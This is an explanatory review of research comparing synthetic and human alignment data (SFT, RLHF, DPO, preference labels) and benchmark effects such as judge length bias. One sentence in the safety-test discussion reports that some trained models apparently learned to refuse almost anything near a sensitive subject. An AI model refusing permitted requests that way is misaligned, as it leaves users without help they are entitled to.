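# Why synthetic alignment data can outscore human data on language-model benchmarks while being less diverse

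## What is compared: training data, benchmarks and diversity

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model can continue a web page but often fails to follow requests. A second, much smaller round of training turns it into an assistant. The data for that round, which researchers often call alignment data, consists of example answers to prompts and judgements about which of two answers is better. People used to supply nearly all of it, but language models now supply a large part. A major reason is that they are cheaper. Lambert's textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that in 2026 a human judgement costs a dollar or more and one from a leading model costs less than a cent.

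Models trained on synthetic data often score higher than those trained on human-written data. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained the same base model, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, separately on a dozen datasets. When trained on ShareGPT, in which chatbots wrote the answers, the model won 70.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a popular test of open-ended answers. When trained on a mixture of the best human-written datasets, it won 35.0%. Yet a common criticism of synthetic data is that it is narrow. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) faulted synthetic prompts for following a fixed list of task types, and Lambert describes how repeated training on a model's own unfiltered output can make rare facts and styles disappear. Narrower examples should teach a model less, so it is puzzling that models trained on them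 often score higher.

Synthetic data does not always outscore human data. On the five tests in the same experiment that have known answers, the human mixture averaged about 40 and ShareGPT about 36, so ShareGPT's better overall average came entirely from AlpacaEval. Alpaca, a dataset in which a model wrote both prompts and answers, reached only 21.9% on AlpacaEval, far below the 58.1% of the volunteer-written OpenAssistant. The gap is smaller for preference judgements, which record which of two answers is better. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best dataset of model judgements raised a model's average across its tests from 56.8 to 61.0, while the best dataset of human judgements raised it to 58.1. In Lambert's view, synthetic example answers have "largely won" today, but the picture for preference judgements is mixed and leading companies still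 prize human ones.

### One prompt through each kind of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of its illustrative user requests is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which serves as the example for every method below.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts with a written answer to that request, here a list of five ideas that includes finding a mentor and taking a course. Training then adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to each token of this answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(token | everything before it), which Wang and colleagues compute over the answer's tokens only. The formula is the same whether a person or a model wrote the answer. It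 doesn't reward the model for favouring a different, equally good list of five ideas unless another training example contains one.

Preference data takes less effort to make, since choosing between answers is usually easier than writing one. Suppose answer A is the list of five ideas and answer B is a warm paragraph of encouragement with no list. If a labeller picks A, the dataset then holds the prompt, with A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one.

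Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such records in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a single number, r. They fit it with a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards mean the labeller is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers A. The assistant then writes new answers to the career prompt, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimisation) shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. The algorithm maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities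 differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the assistant may produce only a single high-reward answer, which here would mean the same five ideas for everyone.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judge with a language model, which reads the career prompt and both answers, often along with a written principle, and chooses between them. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model also criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit a list of principles, and the rewritten answers became SFT examples. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. As an example of noise in human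 labels, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they agreed with their crowdworkers' choices about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the ideal assistant gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the assistant's own probabilities, as β times the log of new probability over old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

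loss = −log σ( β log [π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log [π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here π is the assistant in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley–Terry. Each update makes the list of ideas more likely and the pep talk less likely, with the strongest push on pairs that the assistant currently ranks in the wrong order. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the result to supervised learning. PPO scores new answers that the assistant generates during training, whereas DPO, as Ivison and colleagues point out, uses a fixed file of answers, so it trains only on the styles in that file. Both methods accept labels from a person or a model.

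### Who wrote what

A training record has up to three parts, the prompt, the answer and the label, and "synthetic" can refer to any of them. Six datasets recur in this literature. Databricks, a data-software company, had its employees write Dolly and told them not to use generative AI. Kilcher and colleagues organised the volunteers behind OpenAssistant. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to produce nearly all the data in *Alpaca*. ShareGPT is a collection of chatbot conversations that users chose to publish. It became well known through LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced a chatbot that university researchers had trained on the collection. HH-RLHF comes from Bai and colleagues, and Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, the largest AI-labelled dataset of that period.

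| Dataset | Prompts | Answers | Preference labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Employees | Employees | None | 15,011 pairs |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers | 161,443 messages, of which 8,576 synthetic |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from 175 human-written examples | text-davinci-003 | None | 52,000 pairs |
| ShareGPT | Chatbot users | ChatGPT, and other chatbots in some versions | None | About 70,000 conversations (Vicuna's version) |
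| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | About 162,000 comparisons |
| UltraFeedback | People and models, through six public datasets | 17 models, four answers per prompt | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts |

In HH-RLHF, which people call human preference data, humans typed the prompts and chose between answers, but a model wrote both answers in every pair. InstructGPT's labellers likewise mostly ranked the output of OpenAI's own SFT models. Rafailov and colleagues treat this arrangement as normal. OpenAssistant is the exception, because people ranked replies written mostly by other people, though Kilcher and colleagues concede that some volunteers may have used automated tools.

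When UltraFeedback outscores HH-RLHF, the comparison is between GPT-4's labels and human labels, since models wrote the responses in both datasets. Even the comparison of labels is not clean, because the prompts and the models that wrote the responses also differ. HH-RLHF's responses come from one company's models of 2021 and 2022, while UltraFeedback's come from a pool that includes GPT-4. Comparing ShareGPT with Dolly is closer to comparing model-written answers with human-written ones, although their prompts also differ.

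### How a benchmark produces a score

Exact-answer benchmarks use questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GSM sets school mathematics problems, which Wang and colleagues marked by checking the last number in the model's response against the solution. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, marked by running the model's code. The career prompt could not appear on any of these benchmarks because it has no right answer.

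For prompts like that one, developers use another language model as a judge. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts from five earlier test sets: 252 from the Self-Instruct evaluation, 188 from OpenAssistant's, 156 from Koala's, 129 from Anthropic's and 80 from Vicuna's. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the tested model answered each prompt once, and GPT-4 compared that answer with one from text-davinci-003, in random order, and picked the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model's answer, so 70.5% means about 568 wins out of 805.

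A 50 per cent win rate means only that a model matches the reference model, which may be weak, and a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one. Wang and colleagues also warn that comparing every model with text-davinci-003 may give too much credit to models that merely avoid its particular faults.

In other judge-scored tests, the judge marks each answer instead of choosing between answers. LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 questions, with some guidance, and then grade the answers out of ten. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, which was the basis for the widely repeated claim that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. But in the same grading, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions.

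People can also choose the better response. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website that by June 2023 had collected 42,000 anonymous votes between pairs of chatbots and turned them into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), according to the formula Bai and colleagues give, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

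Human votes and scores from a model judge can disagree badly. In a blind comparison by five of its student authors, Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca beat text-davinci-003 in 90 cases and lost in 89. Wang and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the same data, and it won 21.4% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 when GPT-4 was the judge. The prompts overlapped only in part, and five students are a small panel, so this doesn't prove that either result was wrong, but it does mean that in 2023 whether a model was "as good as text-davinci-003" depended on how it was evaluated.

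### What diversity can mean

Developers who call a dataset diverse usually mean that its prompts are varied, ranging over subjects such as career advice, tax questions, Python errors and bedtime stories. Cui and colleagues drew on six sources to get this variety, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work and their own results to support the view that more varied prompts make for better training.

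Diversity can also mean the number of different words within a single answer, such as one reply to the career prompt. A long reply will nearly always contain more of them than a short one. Wang and colleagues found that AlpacaEval win rates correlated strongly with the average number of distinct tokens in a model's answers (a correlation of 0.96). This is the kind of diversity they mean when they write that GPT-4 favours "long, diverse generations". A model can have this kind of diversity and still say much the same thing every time.

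Diversity also includes differences between answers to different prompts. A reply about careers and a reply about mortgages might share the same opening sentence, five-bullet list and cheerful close. A single generator tends to use a similar style for every prompt. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were short, like those of text-davinci-003.

Diversity across repeated answers to the same prompt needs a separate test. A model given the career request a hundred times may produce dozens of distinct ideas or a hundred lists that all begin by suggesting a mentor. This diversity is easier to measure in a trained model than in a dataset because Dolly and Alpaca mostly contain one answer per prompt, although OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback contain several. The KL penalty in RLHF is partly meant to preserve this diversity.

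Last, a dataset can represent the values and tastes of many people or only a few. Someone preferred the list to the pep talk, but another person might have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues, who hired 40 contractors, said their method aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values at large. Human data can represent very few people. Bai and colleagues report that when they reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data. Dolly drew on nearly 5,000 employees in 40 countries, but Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, acknowledged in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) that they were mostly men at a technology company, with very few doctors or musicians among them.

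A dataset can rank high on one of these and low on another. UltraFeedback has tens of thousands of varied prompts and answers from 17 models, but GPT-4 alone judged which answers were good. Alpaca has 52,000 distinct prompts, but one model wrote all the answers. OpenAssistant covers 35 languages and its rankings include disagreements between people, but most of its text is in English and Spanish, and a small number of enthusiasts wrote a large share of it. The terms "less diverse" and "human" therefore both need a qualifier each time they are used.

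### Five candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed, or their results suggest, five reasons why synthetic answers or labels might score higher despite being more uniform. Several could be true at once.

1. The synthetic data is better, or at least more consistent, than what hurried or mismatched people produce. If so, its lead should survive on exact-answer benchmarks and in blind human votes when the prompts are the same; a lead that only a model judge can see would count against it.
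2. Model-written answers are easier for another model to learn from, because their wording has low perplexity, meaning that the learner already finds it familiar. Rewording correct human answers into a model's phrasing, with the content unchanged, should then improve training, and if it makes no difference the idea is in trouble.
3. The judge shares the data's style and rewards it, whether through self-preference (a taste for text like its own) or a liking for length and tidy formatting. The advantage should shrink under a judge from an unrelated family of models, or once the scoring corrects for length and format, and an advantage that holds steady under both would tell against this account.
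4. The training prompts resemble the test questions, so that the model has in effect practised for the examination. Removing the near-matches from the training data should then lower the score, while an equal lead on questions written after the data was collected would rule overlap out as the main cause.
5. The scores cannot register lost diversity, since a benchmark that marks each answer separately has no way to notice that the answers are alike. This would explain why uniformity costs nothing, though not why the score goes up, and it would fail if making a model's repeated answers more alike, at the same quality, reliably lowered its benchmark results.

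## Comparisons of human and synthetic example answers

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training data. They tested twelve single datasets and two mixtures. The human mixture combines Dolly and OpenAssistant with FLAN V2 and CoT, two collections that researchers assembled from older academic datasets. CoT, short for chain of thought, contains worked solutions written by people. The other mixture adds ShareGPT, Code-Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, three datasets with answers from OpenAI's models.

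The table gives the main rows. BBH is a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, and TydiQA asks questions in 11 languages about a passage that contains the answer. The last column, recalculated from their scores, leaves out AlpacaEval, the only one of the six tests that GPT-4 judged.

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Mean answer length (tokens) | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TydiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Average of six | Average without AlpacaEval |
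|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | – | 33.6 |
| FLAN V2 | People | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
| CoT | People | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 | 39.5 |
| Dolly | People | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 30.5 | 33.9 |
| OpenAssistant | People | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 36.9 | 32.6 |
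| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 | 32.5 |
| ShareGPT | Chatbots | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| Human mixture | People | – | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Human and GPT mixture | Both | – | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 | 42.9 |

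ShareGPT has a higher overall average than the human mixture, 42.0 to 39.2, only because of AlpacaEval. On the other five tests, ShareGPT averages 36.3 and the human mixture averages 40.1. The human mixture leads by a total of 19.0 points on those five tests but trails by 35.5 points on AlpacaEval. The same thing happens with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. ShareGPT leads by 56.3 to 53.6 with AlpacaEval and trails by 52.8 to 55.6 without it.

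Most of the human mixture's lead on the exact-answer tests comes from TydiQA, which accounts for 16.5 of the 19.0 points. Without that test, the two 13B models are almost level (38.3 for the human mixture and 37.7 for ShareGPT), and at 65B ShareGPT is about three points ahead. Training on ShareGPT lowered the 13B model's TydiQA score from 43.2 to 30.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the style of such data and its shortage of examples in other languages. The scoring method may also contribute. TydiQA is scored by word overlap with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full, friendly sentences can lose marks for a correct reply. GPT4-Alpaca scores lower on TydiQA than Alpaca, whose answers are much shorter, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

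Much of the human mixture's strength also comes from one component, CoT, which alone averages 39.5 on the five tests. Its worked solutions account for the high score on school mathematics. Dolly and OpenAssistant, the two human datasets that resemble requests to an assistant, left LLaMA's scores about where they were before training, and ShareGPT beat both with or without AlpacaEval. The comparison between human and synthetic data therefore depends heavily on which human data is used, since human-written worked solutions did better on these tests than chatbot conversations, while human-written conversations did worse.

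Wang and colleagues recruited 18 researchers and students to rate answers to 332 prompts. Like GPT-4, these raters found a large benefit from adding model-written data, but they disagreed with it about one comparison. On AlpacaEval, a 7B model trained on the human and GPT mixture won more often than a 65B model trained on the human mixture alone (48.6% against 43.4%), whereas the human raters found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. ShareGPT's advantage also appeared on two safety tests scored by smaller, specially trained classifiers. Given prompts designed to draw out hateful text, the 13B ShareGPT model produced toxic text 2.5% of the time and the human-mixture model 76.9%. Training on OpenAssistant, which is human-written, brought the figure down to 5.2%, so human authorship alone doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues think some of these models had learned to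 refuse almost anything close to the subject.

### Long answers and strong generators

AlpacaEval scores follow the length of the training answers closely. Only three of the twelve datasets (ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and OpenAssistant) have answers that average more than 100 tokens. Those three have win rates above 50%, and no other dataset passed 22%. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the 13B models' win rates and the number of distinct tokens, so a linear fit on that number alone accounts for about 92% of the variation in win rates.

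This strong correlation doesn't prove that GPT-4 rewards length itself, because longer answers may contain more useful material and better generators may write longer answers. Length and quality rose together in the 2023 data, so nobody could separate their effects. Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting distinct tokens, because it did well on other tasks, but they concluded that its preferences could hide differences in capability. Later audits directly tested judges for length bias.

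Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca come closest to a controlled comparison. GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's prompts but uses new answers written by GPT-4, which are 2.5 times as long. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 21.9% to 63.1%, while the average on the exact-answer tests rose only from 30.4 to 32.5. The new answers were both better and longer, and GPT-4 was also the AlpacaEval judge, so a stronger generator is only one possible reason for the 41-point increase in win rate.

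OpenAssistant's volunteer-written answers scored 58.1%, far above text-davinci-003's and five points below GPT-4's. Anyone who had compared them only with text-davinci-003's in 2023 would have concluded that human answers were far better than synthetic ones.

The model that generates alignment data doesn't need to have been trained as an assistant. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) trained ALMoST, a 7B model, on data from LLaMA models that had no such training. They assumed that a larger model with more examples in its prompt would usually give a better answer than a smaller one with fewer, and used this rule to label about 13,000 comparisons without human annotators. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to choose the best of four candidate replies at each step as LLaMA wrote about 20,000 example conversations.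 They then trained the 7B model on these conversations, followed by reinforcement learning.

With GPT-4 as the judge on Vicuna's 80 questions, ALMoST won about 75% of its comparisons with larger versions of Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. It lost to Vicuna, whose training data came from ChatGPT. These results are weak evidence about human answers, because the Dolly and OpenAssistant models were built on Pythia, while ALMoST was built on LLaMA. When Wang and colleagues trained Pythia and LLaMA models of about 7B parameters on the same data mixture, the Pythia model won 23.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval and the LLaMA model won 48.6%. The base model alone could therefore account for much of ALMoST's lead over Dolly and OpenAssistant. Despite its wins, ALMoST scored only 28.9 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, against 31.3 for the base LLaMA model and 40.3 for Alpaca.

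Kim and colleagues also found that the way they obtained the answers affected the results. An early version trained on conversations from a standard prompt won only 15% of comparisons against Alpaca. A prompt with longer and more faithful sample replies raised the win rate to 40%, and selection by the reward model raised it to 54.3%. All three sets of conversations were synthetic and came from the same family of generators.

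### Replacing human examples a few at a time

The strongest counter-evidence comes from narrower tasks. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) used eight datasets on fact verification, where a model reads a passage and decides whether a claim is true, and question answering, where it answers a question from the passage. They gave GPT-3.5 the original human-written passages and three human-written examples, and had it write new claims or questions and their answers. They then trained Llama 3 8B on datasets of constant size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones, and always tested it on human-written questions.

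Purely synthetic data did worse than the same amount of human data on all eight datasets. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. In further tests within that last 10%, using 5,000 training examples for most datasets, swapping 125 human examples back in reliably improved on the purely synthetic version. The pattern held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples, so a weak generator does not fully explain it.

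Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples would help as much as a few more human ones. On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 200 human examples helped as much as about 17,700 synthetic ones on average, or roughly 88 synthetic examples for each human one. For a dataset of questions about fairy tales, the estimate was in the hundreds of thousands, which they advise readers not to take literally. On FEVER, a set of claims drawn from Wikipedia, extra data of either kind soon stopped helping, though the model reached that point sooner with a few human examples.

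They measured diversity by the share of duplicated claims or questions. In all four fact-verification datasets, the synthetic claims had fewer duplicates than the human ones (5.5% against 20.3% in FEVER), yet the models trained on them did worse. This is some evidence against the idea that more varied data leads to higher scores, although duplicate counts are a crude measure of diversity, since two claims can differ in wording and test the same thing.

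The human examples may have had an advantage because they taught the model the habits of the people who wrote the test. The human question-writers tended to ask about things near the start of a passage, while GPT-3.5 drew on more varied parts of it and copied more of its wording. Ashok and May checked for this by training on some fact-verification datasets and testing on another. Accuracy still fell with more synthetic data, so shared habits don't fully explain the human advantage. But it fell steadily, without the sharp drop at the end. The outsized value of the last few human examples therefore seems to depend on their coming from the same source as the test.

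It's also unclear how far this carries over to assistants. A fact-checking claim has a correct label, and the researchers had thousands of human examples in exactly the format of the test. A developer who wants a model to handle any request doesn't have such examples. The human data also includes WANLI, whose examples GPT-3 drafted before crowdworkers revised and labelled them. The gap may also be small with other models. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports a difference of at most about 2% between human and synthetic training data for Gemma and Qwen models classifying text in many languages.

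### Newer models and mathematical reasoning

By 2025 the most interesting comparisons were in mathematics, where final answers can be checked without a judge. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers with a background in competition mathematics to solve 50 problems while writing down their thinking in detail. They also collected solutions to the same problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They then trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions separately and tested it on 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

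| Training solutions | Number | Mean length (tokens) | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, four successive versions | 50 | 2,679 to 3,171 | 3.9 to 5.5% |
| Human, then edited by a model | 50 | 1,367 to 2,591 | 7.8 to 10.0% |
| Ordinary chat model | 2,499 to 4,953 | 1,162 to 1,214 | 11.5 to 12.3% |
| QwQ | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% |
| QwQ, wrong final answers only | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2% |
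| QwQ, ten problems with five solutions each | 50 | 3,445 | 21.2% |

This comparison is much better controlled than those from 2023. The volunteers and QwQ solved the same problems and supplied the same number of examples, and GPT-4's preferences could not affect the score. The solutions differed somewhat in length, but training on a set of QwQ solutions that averaged 2,421 tokens, shorter than any version of the human ones, still gave 19.7%. Training on the human solutions did no better than putting 20 of QwQ's solutions in the base model's prompt without any training, which gave 5.4%.

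Correctness doesn't explain the gap either, since solutions with wrong final answers worked as well as right ones. Du and colleagues attribute part of the gap to consistency. Several people wrote the human solutions, each in their own style, while QwQ's style stayed the same. They also noticed that people tend to write up a solution after finding it, stating the conclusion before the steps that led to it, so the fourth version put the steps back in the order of discovery, but this did not help. Having a model edit the human text helped somewhat, but not enough to match QwQ. QwQ's text may also have been more familiar to the learner, since both models come from Alibaba's Qwen family.

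In the last row of the table, cutting the number of different problems from 50 to 10, with five solutions to each, did not lower the score. The datasets are tiny and the ability is narrow, so this doesn't show that variety is useless in general. But for starting a model on long reasoning, the source of the solutions seems to have mattered a great deal and the variety of the problems little.

*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a result in the same direction. The researchers gave a model part of a human solution as a hint, had it write out its own reasoning, and trained it on that reasoning. Training on the raw human solutions gave substantially weaker results, both immediately and after a later round of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the human text being too far from the model's own way of reasoning. This explanation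 needs tests that keep the question fixed and change only the wording.

In competition mathematics, synthetic answers now beat human ones by a wide margin on exact-answer tests. They can therefore win without a model as judge, contrary to one reading of the 2023 table. The comparison between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca has held up well. Nearly 5,000 solutions from an ordinary chat model helped Qwen much less than 50 from QwQ, so being synthetic was no advantage in itself.

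### Length, prompts, size and the strength of the generator

Length can distort a comparison even when no judge sees the answers. SFT sums the loss over every answer token, so longer answers give the model more to learn from for the same number of examples. *Third Eye* (2026) compares a model trained on its own verified solutions with one trained on the reference solutions to the same problems. Training on the reference solutions gave results 11.56 percentage points worse. However, those solutions had only 41 to 61% as many tokens per example, and the Llama model trained on them wrote code with syntax errors 18.55% of the time, up from 1.66%. *Third Eye* warns against concluding that correct reference solutions are inferior.

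Prompts also differ in most of the comparisons. ShareGPT, the most successful synthetic dataset of 2023, has prompts from real users, while Alpaca's come from a model. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They had Llama 3.1 405B answer real users' prompts and compared the result with Magpie, a collection in which models wrote both prompts and answers. GPT-4 scored the trained models out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. With the same generator and 49,052 examples in each dataset, a Llama 3.1 8B model scored 6.20 after training on the human prompts and 5.61 after training on the synthetic ones. With 200,000 examples and Google's Gemma 2 as the generator, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. LMSYS published both MT-Bench and the collection of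 user prompts, so some resemblance between them may have raised the scores for human prompts. Even so, the best data in this study combined human prompts with model answers, so it was neither purely human nor purely synthetic.

The human and synthetic datasets being compared often differ in size by a factor of five or ten. Wang and colleagues had 168,864 examples in their version of ShareGPT and 15,011 in Dolly. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) compares two versions of an open French and English model, one tuned only on human-made data and one tuned mainly on synthetic data. The synthetic version scored nearly 20 points higher on school mathematics and about the same on multilingual tests, but it was tuned on almost 1.4 million examples, against about 215,000 for the human version.

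Ashok and May compare equal numbers of human and synthetic examples to find which kind is more useful per example. A developer with a fixed budget also needs a comparison at equal cost, because synthetic examples are much cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference record costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one for the same kind of conversation about one cent, so $1,000 buys 769 human records or about 98,000 synthetic ones. A comparison at equal cost can easily favor a different kind of example than a comparison at equal numbers.

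The strength of the generator is the hardest of these to hold constant, since "synthetic" answers can come from any model, from text-davinci-003 to the best of the day. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on users' prompts with answers that chatbots had given in 2023, choosing the best where there were several, and it scored 4.15. It scored 6.82 when trained on Llama 3.1 405B's answers to prompts from the same collection. Human answers also vary with who wrote them, from Dolly's office workers to Du's competition mathematicians, but researchers seldom measure how good the writers were. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) isolated the generator's effect by collecting answers to the same user prompts from more than 50 open-weight models. A training set drawn from these answers beat a well-known mixture from the Allen Institute for AI with only 40% as many examples. Their collection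 allows close comparisons between generators, but it includes no human-written answers.

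## Comparisons of human and synthetic preference data

Models wrote both answers in most preference pairs, so "human" and "synthetic" usually describe whether a person or a model labeled one answer as better. This should allow a cleaner comparison than example answers do, since a researcher can keep the prompts and answers fixed and change only the labeler. Few researchers have done this, and most compare whole datasets instead.

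### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback does best in the largest of these comparisons. For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Pythia-12B and included several sizes of the same family, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They mixed the models this way because a reward model can learn to reward a style if the best answers always share it. When small and large models of one family write alike but differ in quality, style is less useful for predicting which answer is better.

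GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: following the instructions, truthfulness, honesty about uncertainty, and helpfulness. The prompt defined each score, presented the four answers together and instructed GPT-4 to explain each score it gave. The answer with the higher average across the four aspects becomes the preferred one. For example, if the list of career ideas gets 5, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4.5, and the pep talk gets 2, 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.25, the list is preferred. In a separate request, GPT-4 criticised each answer and gave it one overall score, which can also be used to form pairs.

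Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs and compared their choices with GPT-4's. Ties were possible, so random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another 55 to 58% of the time. GPT-4 therefore predicted a student's choice about as well as another student did.

GPT-4 and the students disagreed more about particular kinds of prompts than their averages suggest. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, the average win rate over three test sets was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students. But GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than the students' on Evol-Instruct and almost 15 points higher on UltraChat, and these two differences nearly cancelled in the average.

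Training on these labels also raised judged scores much more than accuracy. Reinforcement learning with an UltraFeedback reward model increased the model's average win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 52.9% to 69.7%, while its average score on 11 question-answering benchmarks with known answers rose only from 63.3 to 64.3. Cui and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported the same pattern for RLHF, so it isn't specific to AI labels.

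### Fourteen datasets and one starting model

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train separate copies of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 already trained with SFT, on 14 preference datasets, counting UltraFeedback's two scoring methods separately. They tested each copy on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows 11 of the 14 datasets and follows their classification into human and synthetic. The exact-answer column, recalculated from their scores, averages the three categories with known answers: factuality, reasoning and coding.

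| Preference data | Class | Pairs | Exact-answer | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 49.4 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 48.1 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Human | 20,465 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
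| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Human | 34,269 | 47.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 48.7 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 49.3 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca | Synthetic | 12,859 | 49.4 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 48.8 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
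| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 50.3 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspects | Synthetic | 60,908 | 50.7 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

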